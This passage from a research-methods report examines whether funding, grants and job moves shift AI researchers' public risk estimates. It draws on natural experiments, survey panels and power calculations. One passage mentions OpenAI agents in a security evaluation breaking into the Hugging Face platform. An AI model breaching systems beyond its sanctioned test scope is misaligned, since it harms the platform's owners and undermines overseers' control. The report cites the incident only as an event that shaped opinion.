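The closest study of donations and public statements is *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), which examines comments on proposed US federal rules. Agencies must invite these comments, and both companies and nonprofits submit them. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from large companies' charitable foundations. In one suggestive case it mentions, an association of children's dentists called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then called the evidence "unclear" after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million.

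To look for a general pattern, they compared each pair of a company and a nonprofit with itself at other times. In a typical year, only 0.175% of possible pairs commented on the same rule. A pair was 76% more likely to do so if the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. Because each pair was compared with itself, lasting shared interests, such as those of a drug company and a health charity, cannot explain the increase.

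Bertrand and colleagues also checked donations made in the year after the comments. In their strictest comparison, these later donations were not associated with more joint commenting. If companies and nonprofits had simply been growing closer over time, donations both before and after the comments should have been associated with joint commenting.

The evidence on what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. After a donation, the nonprofit's and the company's comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar in wording than was usual for that pair, but the estimate falls slightly short of conventional statistical significance. A separate test of tone gave no sign that the nonprofits were using the companies' vocabulary to argue against them.

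There are two main readings of these results. Nonprofits may have changed what they said in return for money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments-for-sale". Or companies may have given money to nonprofits that happened to agree with them at the time, so that those nonprofits could afford to comment, which they call "comments facilitation". The study doesn't establish which is right, although the second reading requires companies to be very good at noticing when a nonprofit comes to agree with them.

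Facilitation could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose two researchers each publish two estimates a year, one always 30% and the other always 2%. The average published estimate is 16%. If a grant lets the first researcher publish eight times a year, the average rises to 24.4%, although neither has changed their mind. Recording one value per person per period keeps a study from mistaking this rise for a change of view, but the study should also count how often each person publishes, because the public sees estimates that average 24.4%.

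The comparison of pairs could itself be adapted to risk claims. An investigator would measure the gap between a researcher's p(doom) and the estimate that each funder has published, then estimate:

gap = researcher–funder pair effect + funder-by-year effect + β × (this funder recently paid this researcher) + error

A negative β means that researchers move towards the views of whoever funds them. Nobody needs to decide beforehand whether philanthropists reward alarm. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 10% takes a grant from a funder who puts it at 20%, and then says 15%, while unfunded researchers who started at 10% say 12%. The gap with the funder shrinks by 5 points for the grantee and 2 for the others, so the estimate of β is −3. The funder-by-year effect removes the 2 points that everyone moved. Grants that arrive a year after the statements would provide the same check that Bertrand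 and colleagues used.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

A funder can also influence the evidence without changing anyone's opinion. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Pharmaceutical companies tend to fund trials of better drugs and test them against weaker competitors, so their trials would look favourable even if funding had no effect on the results. Oostrom therefore compared trials of exactly the same drugs that had different sponsors.

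The antidepressant paroxetine shows how this works. The figures are the average shares of patients who responded to treatment:

| | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Manufacturer not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The drug's advantage over the placebo was 16 − 2 = 14 points larger when its manufacturer was involved. Across all the drugs, manufacturer sponsorship raised a drug's reported advantage over the alternatives by 49%.

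Most of this effect seems to come from companies leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Oostrom roughly estimates that including the missing trials would remove between 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on how many there were. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, though other rules and habits were also changing then. Differences in dosage, trial length and the patients' average age or illness did not explain the effect.

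The equivalent for AI would be to compare studies that ask the same question but have different sponsors. Several organisations might test whether the same model can help a novice make a biological weapon, some with funding from the lab, some with philanthropic funding and some with public funding. If the lab-funded reports were consistently more reassuring, the choice of model could not be the reason, but the choice of tests might be, so the investigator would also need to compare the tests.

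Unpublished work is just as important. A grantee who finds that a feared capability is absent may think the result too dull to write up, and a lab may think an alarming result too sensitive to release. Even if every published report is honest, the published record could therefore be skewed in each sponsor's favour. Funders could reveal which results are missing by registering the studies they commission before anyone knows the results.

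Finding out who paid for published papers is easier. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used funding information, mainly from acknowledgements, for about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, they report that large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. They studied citations rather than risk claims, but the same records could show when a researcher first took money from a given source. They treat their figures as a lower bound. Authors may leave funders out, and Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for language-technology research does not require authors at its conferences to declare conflicts of interest.

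### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The most dramatic loss of AI safety funding so far came when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw money that the company did not have (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023). The staff of its Future Fund resigned that week and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. The fund had awarded $160 million by September (Fortune, 2022).

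One great strength of the FTX collapse as a natural experiment is that it was caused by fraud at a cryptocurrency business, which had nothing to do with what any grantee thought about AI. Grantees are also unlikely to have anticipated it, since even the fund's staff seem to have been surprised. They had announced the AI prize seven weeks earlier and planned to accept entries until 23 December.

Many individuals with small grants lost funding, as did Lionel Levine's group at Cornell if any of its $1.5 million for AI alignment research was still unpaid. The fund had also promised AI Impacts up to $250,000 towards repeating its survey of AI researchers, one of the few regular sources of data on their risk estimates. People the fund had already paid might have to return the money, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover what it gave away.

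Simply comparing FTX grantees with other researchers would still be misleading. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 19 days after the bankruptcy, and people already preoccupied with AI risk may have reacted to it differently from other AI researchers.

People who worked on similar problems with Open Philanthropy's money are the natural comparison group for FTX's grantees, but they had a funding shock too. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields in November 2022, partly because FTX's collapse left more projects competing for its money and partly because its own assets had shrunk. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* announced a stricter standard, which only about 55% of its spending in those fields over the previous 18 months would have met. If, for example, half of FTX's grantees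 found new money and 45% of the comparison group failed to get their grants renewed, the two groups' rates of loss would differ by only 5 percentage points.

Replacement funding also makes the loss of FTX grants harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy invited FTX's former grantees to apply and judged the applications by its usual standard. Someone who lost a grant therefore had an urgent reason to impress another funder with similar concerns. If philanthropists reward alarm, losing the money might have made grantees sound more worried, at least until they found a replacement.

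The scandal also damaged the reputation of the causes Bankman-Fried had supported. Some grantees may have talked less about extinction to avoid reminding people of him, which would look the same as grantees becoming less alarmed when their funding stopped.

A better comparison would use only FTX grantees, some of whom had received all their money by November 2022 while others were waiting for instalments. Fortune reports, for example, that the news organisation ProPublica was still expecting payments in 2023 and 2024 from a related Bankman-Fried foundation. Two AI researchers with the same kind of grant would have shared the embarrassing association with FTX and lived through the same release of ChatGPT, but only the one awaiting payment would have lost expected income. However, researchers who had been paid risked having to return the money, which complicates the comparison. Nobody appears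 to have tried it.

In 2022 the fund also assigned people partly at random to two grant-making programmes. One gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 or more to distribute, and the other invited people to recommend grants without a budget. The budget-holders were paid for their grant-making and gained influence in the field, so an investigator could test whether their risk claims changed more than the recommenders' did. But the arrangement lasted only about six months, and the investigator would need to know exactly which assignments were random.

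### Funding changes from 2024 to 2026

Later changes in funding have been less sudden, and most depended more on what grantees say. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several areas. Lightcone Infrastructure was among the organisations that lost support. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk since long before the subject was mainstream. The donors withdrew partly because controversial grants took up their attention and caused them trouble. Grantees' public statements affect how controversial they are, so their claims may have contributed to the loss of funding.

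Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it sought to work with more donors. The new name did not change any grantee's income, but having more possible funders might gradually give researchers less reason to please any one of them.

Cuts in US government grants are a cleaner natural experiment. In spring 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them because of their subject. That summer it suspended about 300 grants at UCLA during a political dispute with the university as a whole, until a judge ordered it to restore them. A UCLA computer scientist's opinion about AI catastrophe had no bearing on that suspension. However, it lasted only weeks, and the agency has no obvious preference about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, so there is no clear prediction to test. Longer cuts could be more useful, because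 they may push academics towards labs or philanthropists for reasons unrelated to their views.

New money is also arriving from the owners of AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion and promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's employees are also donating shares.

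If Anthropic's shareholders become able to sell their shares, the stock market will largely determine when a wave of donations begins. A study could compare researchers who receive some of that money with similar researchers who don't, before and after the sales. As with other donors who own shares, the most informative outcome would be how grantees judge the company, since a grantee might please a donor from Anthropic by sounding very worried about AI in general.

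### Applicants just above and just below the line

The best way to deal with selection may be to study people who nearly received a grant. Suppose a funder scores applications out of ten and supports those with at least 6. Someone who scores 6.1 probably resembles someone who scores 5.9 in talent, ambition and prior concern about AI, but only one of them gets the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and have used it with the scores of the US National Institutes of Health to test whether grants lead scientists to publish more. For risk claims:

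effect of crossing the line = average change in claims just above it − average change just below it

In an invented example, applicants just above the funding line raise their p(doom) from 20% to 24%, while those just below go from 20% to 21%, so crossing the line adds 3 points. Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere and some successful ones will withdraw, so this estimate needs the same correction as when some members of a closed team stay at the company. If 90% of those above the line and 30% of those below it end up with funding, the effect of funding itself is 3 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 5 points.

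The design fails if someone can raise favoured applicants' scores above the cutoff. A grant-maker who likes an applicant with a score of 5.9 may find a reason to raise it. An unusual number of scores just above 6 would be a sign of this, like the clustering of federal salaries just below a threshold. An investigator should also check that applicants just above and just below the cutoff made similar risk claims before they applied.

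Real funders rarely have such a clear cutoff. In the Future Fund's open call, 20% of applications scored at least 6 out of 10 with the first reviewer. The fund supported 18% of those and 9% of all applications that scored at least 4, which implies that it supported only about 1% of those that scored at least 4 but below 6. A high first score clearly helped, but most applications that had one were still rejected. Only 15 of the 69 successful applications were about AI.

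Open Philanthropy's review of its grants after FTX collapsed came closer to a natural experiment. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in those fields over 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and sorted them into tiers. They then decided to fund the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions. They set this cutoff only after ranking the grants, and based it on how much money was available, so neither the grantees nor the staff ranking them could have deliberately placed a grant just above it. An investigator could compare the risk claims of grantees in the fourth and fifth tiers before and after their next renewal. But readers of the announcement doubted that the tiers were precise, and Open Philanthropy has not published the ranking. Several organisations, including Lightcone, said they would be happy for it to publish their own rankings.

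The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, may have the most suitable applicants to study. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000, and accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening. That implies that roughly as many applicants were rejected after serious consideration. For someone living on such a grant, the decision matters nearly as much as a job offer.

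An investigator would need each application's score before the final decision, the funding cutoff at the time, the payments made, and any money applicants received from other sources. They would also need risk claims from both funded and rejected applicants, preferably from a survey, because rejected applicants may leave the field and stop commenting in public. Funders hold the scores and the names of rejected applicants, though the administrators of the bankrupt business may now hold the Future Fund's records. Applicants expect confidentiality, and even among the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, 52 asked it not to publish a report on their grants. A university could link the scores to survey answers and remove the names before anyone analysed the data. The university should have the right to publish whatever the results, since a funder would have an interest in whether its money changes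 what people say.

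## Whether there are enough cases

A before-and-after study can use a researcher's change of job or funding only if the date of the change is known and the researcher made comparable risk claims before and after it. A similar researcher whose job and funding stayed the same must also have made comparable claims at about the same times. Very few public cases meet all these requirements.

### From known moves to usable cases

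A list of 25 well-documented movers quickly yields small groups when divided by type of move. Seventeen left or lost jobs at labs, from Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 to the three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Two, Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, joined Anthropic. The other six, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Elon Musk, founded organisations.

| Requirement | Movers remaining |
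|---|---|
| Publicly known move | 25 |
| Date known to within about a month | 22 |
| A known risk claim from before the move and another from after it | 7 |
| Both claims answer much the same question | 1 |
| A matched stayer answered that question too | 0 |

The seven are Hinton, Jacob Coxon, Karnofsky, Matthew Barnett, Bengio, LeCun and Musk. Only LeCun clearly gave the same answer to the same question, and his estimate of the risk was too low to fall further. A thorough search of podcasts and old forum posts would probably add some people, but each would still need a matched stayer.

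Including less famous people could enlarge the pool, though perhaps not by much. "Pacing the Frontier", the lab employees' letter of July 2026, had 867 named signatories on the day it appeared. If 15% of them changed employer within a year, a tenth of those had already publicly stated a probability of catastrophe, and half of that tenth stated one again after the move, there would be six or seven cases.

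### Why famous movers are a biased sample

Many movers became famous because of what they said when they moved, so a study of famous movers partly selects people by the result it is meant to measure. If 100 researchers left labs and leaving had no effect on average, their changes in p(doom) might be normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If journalists wrote only about those whose estimates rose by 15 points or more, they would cover about 16 people, whose average rise would be about 23 points. Anyone who studied only that coverage would conclude that leaving a lab makes researchers much more worried about AI.

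Adding more famous cases would reduce random error, but the 23-point bias would remain even with 160 people. For joiners the bias probably takes a different form, since newspapers don't report when a researcher takes a job and stops posting about extinction. An investigator needs a list of everyone who moved, compiled without regard to what they said.

### The smallest effect a study could detect

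The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. To "find" an effect means to get a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. For a comparison of movers' and stayers' changes,

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × s × √(1/movers + 1/stayers)

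Here s is the standard deviation of individual changes, which measures how much the shift in claims varies from person to person. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the 5% test, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to pass.

Suppose a determined search finds 20 usable movers and 60 stayers, and s is 15 points. The minimum detectable effect is then 2.8 × 15 × √(1/20 + 1/60), or about 11 points. Detecting a 3-point effect, which would still matter a good deal to someone who starts at 10%, would require about 392 people in each group. Extra stayers are easier to find than extra movers, but they hardly help. With 20 movers and an unlimited number of stayers, the minimum detectable effect is still 9.4 points.

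A small study can mislead whether or not it finds an effect. With 20 movers and 60 stayers, an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +8 points, so it would not show that money has no influence. If the true effect were 3 points, the study would have only about one chance in eight of finding a statistically significant result, and any such result would be at least 7.6 points in size, more than twice the true effect.

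The calculation also assumes that each mover provides independent evidence. People who leave the same lab have read the same internal messages and lived through the same quarrels, so their claims may change together. If each lab supplies an equal number of movers, then

effective number of movers = movers ÷ (1 + (movers per lab − 1) × correlation)

If colleagues' changes have a correlation of 0.2, 20 movers from four labs are equivalent to about 11 independent movers (20 ÷ 1.8). The minimum detectable effect then rises to about 14 points, assuming that the stayers' changes are independent. Comparing leavers with stayers from the same lab would remove some of the influences they share, but an investigator could barely estimate the correlation from only four labs.

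Everything depends heavily on s, as these figures show:

| s (points) | 20 movers, 60 stayers | The same, with movers from four labs | People needed in each group to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 44 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 175 |
| 15 | 10.8 | 13.7 | 392 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 697 |

### What the Harvard survey suggests about s

The value of 15 for s is an assumption, but Kestin and Soares' survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 offers a rough check. Answers from the 89 matched attendees rose by 6 points on average, but individual changes varied widely. About 61% chose the same answer both times, 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. Those figures imply that s was at least 11 points after about an hour.

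AI researchers may change their minds less readily than a general audience. Attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, eight gave the same answer both times and two lowered their estimates, which puts s at roughly 8. But ten people is a very small sample, and the answers were in seven broad bands, so moving up one band could count as 10 to 20 points.

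The survey is weak evidence of how much views change over years. People answered again only an hour later, when they could remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. They had seen no new models and read no news in between, and a talk's effect may fade within weeks. There was also no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Although the survey took only one evening, 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first form (31%) do not appear in the matched sample, so a three-year study would probably lose many more.

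Asking people more often would reduce s, because part of it is noise. Suppose each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 9 points. The difference between two answers then has noise of about 13 points, which accounts for most of an s of 15. If an investigator averages four answers from before the move and four from after, and the errors are independent, the noise halves and s falls to about 10. The minimum detectable effect for 20 movers and 60 stayers then falls from 11 points to about 7. Adding 25 movers and 75 stayers would achieve the same improvement, but collecting six more answers from each person would be much cheaper.

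### Events that affect everyone

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed many people's expectations about AI at once. The same probably happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A difference-in-differences comparison removes the effect of such a shock only if the shock changes movers' and stayers' claims equally.

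People inside a lab may react more strongly than outsiders. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff could ask colleagues what the agents had done, while outsiders had to wait for published accounts. Staff also knew the people responsible for the safeguards, and many owned shares in the company. What they knew might have alarmed or reassured them, and loyalty or their shares might have led them to play the incident down.

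Suppose the attack raised p(doom) by 8 points among OpenAI's staff and by 3 among outsiders. Someone who had joined in June would raise their estimate by 8 points, so a comparison with outsiders would show that joining added 5 points. This would be a real consequence of working there, but it would have nothing to do with pay. Someone who had left in June would raise theirs by only 3 points, so a comparison with former colleagues would make leaving seem to have lowered it by 5.

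An investigator can check for this by looking at people who didn't move. If those inside the lab and those outside it diverge after an event, neither group is a safe comparison for people who moved between them around that time. But discarding every move close to a major event could leave almost no cases. Between July and September 2026 alone, there were the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and three chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Such events may also cause resignations, in which case moves will tend to cluster around them.

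### When people move at different times

Resignations are spread over years, and Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that when timing varies like this, the standard regression's estimate of β is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons. Some of these comparisons use people who have already moved as if they were stayers, which can badly distort the estimate if the effect of moving grows with time.

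In this invented example, the only change is that leaving a lab raises a person's stated p(doom) by 2 points at first and by 10 points one period later, perhaps because leavers gradually become more outspoken.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early leaver (goes after period 1) | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Late leaver (goes after period 2) | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Between periods 1 and 2, the late leaver is still at the lab and is a valid comparison for the early leaver, so the estimate is 2 − 0 = 2 points. Between periods 2 and 3, the regression compares the late leaver's rise of 2 points with the early leaver's rise of 8, which gives −6. With only these two people, the regression estimate is the average of the two comparisons, −2, even though leaving raised both people's claims in every period after their departure. Adding a stayer who remains at 10% throughout raises the estimate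 to +2, which is still less than half the true average of 4.7.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a widely used remedy, also in 2021. Their method separately compares the people who moved in each period with people who have not moved, then averages the results. In the example with a stayer, it gives the correct 4.7. But the method needs enough movers in each period. With 20 movers spread over three years, many groups would contain one or two people, and a single odd interview could determine a group's result.

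### Surveys that went back to the same researchers

Surveys avoid several of these difficulties because everyone, famous or not, answers the same question at about the same time. A few have gone back to the same AI researchers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues believed their study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was the first to do so. In 2019 they contacted all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They received 84 replies and matched 49 to the earlier answers.

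The group's estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of such machines existing moved from 2062 to 2076, but the sample was too small to rule out random variation. Zhang and colleagues also asked how likely it was that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", but they combined the answers of recontacted and newly contacted researchers, so they did not report how individuals' views of the danger had changed.

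Panels are hard to keep together. Only 49 of the original respondents (14%) gave usable answers three years later. If a tenth of those 49 had moved between a university and a lab, the study would have had about five movers. At the same rate of loss, a study that needed 392 movers at the end would have to start with about 2,800 people who were going to move.

For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before, to form a "matched panel". That is the right approach, but the published summary covers only the main sample and has no matched results. In that sample, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Different people answered in the two years, so we can't tell how much of the rise came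 from researchers changing their minds.

If AI Impacts still has the matched answers, someone could add employment histories to them. The organisers would have to do or supervise this work, because the public data is anonymous. The sample would probably be small, and it would miss reactions to ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed.

The next survey in the series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), took place in October 2023 and reached people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Most of its questions were the same as before, so it is useful for tracking the field's average opinion, but comparing averages does not show how individuals' opinions changed. The organisers also gave most questions to only a random subset of participants, so even someone who took part in two surveys may not have answered the same risk question in both.

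### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best existing source is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who agreed to answer questions about once a month. They include 76 people in industry, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year's participation and gives prizes for accurate forecasts.

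Lab employees were harder to recruit than other experts. About 18% of the people invited worked at leading labs, but only 8% of those who responded did. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both imbalances and found that their averages barely changed. Although such weighting can correct an average, it doesn't add any lab employees whose departures could be studied. The number of experts completing the survey also fell by 23% between the first two waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

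In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-wave question for the first time. Respondents forecast the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, who answered both times. Over nine months, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

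The scale measures impact rather than risk, so someone who expects a cure for every disease and someone who expects extinction could both choose the top level. The results still show why the choice of comparison group matters. The experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. If the forecast of an expert who joined a lab had risen by 0.30, joining would appear to raise expectations when compared with the other experts and to lower them when compared with the superforecasters.

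The panel also now has a baseline for risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its members about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if rapidly. The survey closed about a month before the Hugging Face attack and three months before Coxon resigned. If the institute asks the question again, it will have answers from the same people before and after those events and any job changes since.

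The wording of one of the panel's first questions has caused a dispute. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of that scenario. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone might answer 30% because they are almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", or only because 30% is their best guess. The institute revised its description of the result in December 2025. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee. One of the report's authors replied that people only had to pick the closest match, and that no single question could cover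 every possibility.

Some of this matters less for a before-and-after comparison, because people answer the same odd question both times. But predictions about other people's votes are a poor measure of a mover's own beliefs. Someone who joins a lab might become convinced that progress will be rapid and still expect the rest of the panel to disagree. The format of a question also has to stay the same, because a change between two waves could swamp any effect of a new job. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with examples of other rare events to guide them.

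For a study of movers, the panel's most important gap may be in its employment records. Murphy and colleagues recorded each expert's main affiliation at enrolment, but they do not appear to describe any later check for job changes. The institute could easily add questions about job changes, shares and grants. If each year a tenth of the 20 lab employees left and 2% of the other experts joined a lab, there would be about 25 movers after three years, or 19 if a quarter of them dropped out. With s at 15, the minimum detectable effect would be about 10 points, so the study would improve on collecting press interviews but still fall far short of detecting an effect of 3 points.

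### A panel built for the purpose

A panel designed around job and funding changes could do considerably better. What follows is a proposal.

The study would enrol about 630 people before they move, including lab employees in both safety and product work, academics, safety charity staff, and applicants for lab jobs or grants. If 10% of them change employer, funder or ownership stake each year, and 30% drop out over three years, about 120 movers and 320 stayers would remain. If collecting several answers before and after each move reduces s to 10, the minimum detectable effect is about 3 points. It is closer to 5 points if the movers come from ten employers and colleagues' changes in answers correlate at 0.2.

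Participants would answer a short survey every three months, in wording that never changes. It would ask for:

- the probability of a defined catastrophe by a fixed date, under slow and rapid AI progress;
- the date by which they expect AI that can do nearly all human work;
- their support for specific policies, such as a temporary halt to training;
- a score for the conduct of each leading lab, including their own.

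A few questions on unrelated subjects would help show whether new recruits are absorbing their colleagues' general outlook. At the expert panel's rate of about $167 per survey, paying participants would cost roughly $420,000 a year.

Every survey would also ask about employment, funding and equity. Participants would give the dates when they first discussed, accepted and started any new job, and when they learned of any grant decision. They would report the share of their wealth in each lab and their next vesting date in broad bands, since exact answers could identify them. The organisers would make a particular effort to keep people who leave a lab in the panel, because losing the angriest or the most contented leavers would bias the result.

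The survey would need safeguards to protect anonymity. A university could keep names in a separate file, give the analysts only codes, and withhold results for any group of fewer than ten people. The questions would ask only for opinions, not the evidence behind them, so employees would not have to reveal confidential information. No lab should see individual answers or pay for the study. Philanthropic money raises a similar problem because a donor may be one of the funders under study. For instance, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A public research agency, or a group of funders with opposing interests and no say over publication, would be a better choice.

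Before the first survey, the investigators would preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses and methods. The plan would state which way each employer's incentive should push each answer. They could then count a change as positive if it goes in the predicted direction, so that opposite effects at different labs do not cancel out. If a company's interests change, the investigators could publish a new prediction, but it would apply only to people who move after that date. The plan would also specify how to choose stayers, how to handle people who drop out, and how to analyze the data without ever treating earlier movers as stayers.

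The first survey must also come before the change being studied. For example, investigators could study the effect of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing only if they had asked its employees about AI risk beforehand.
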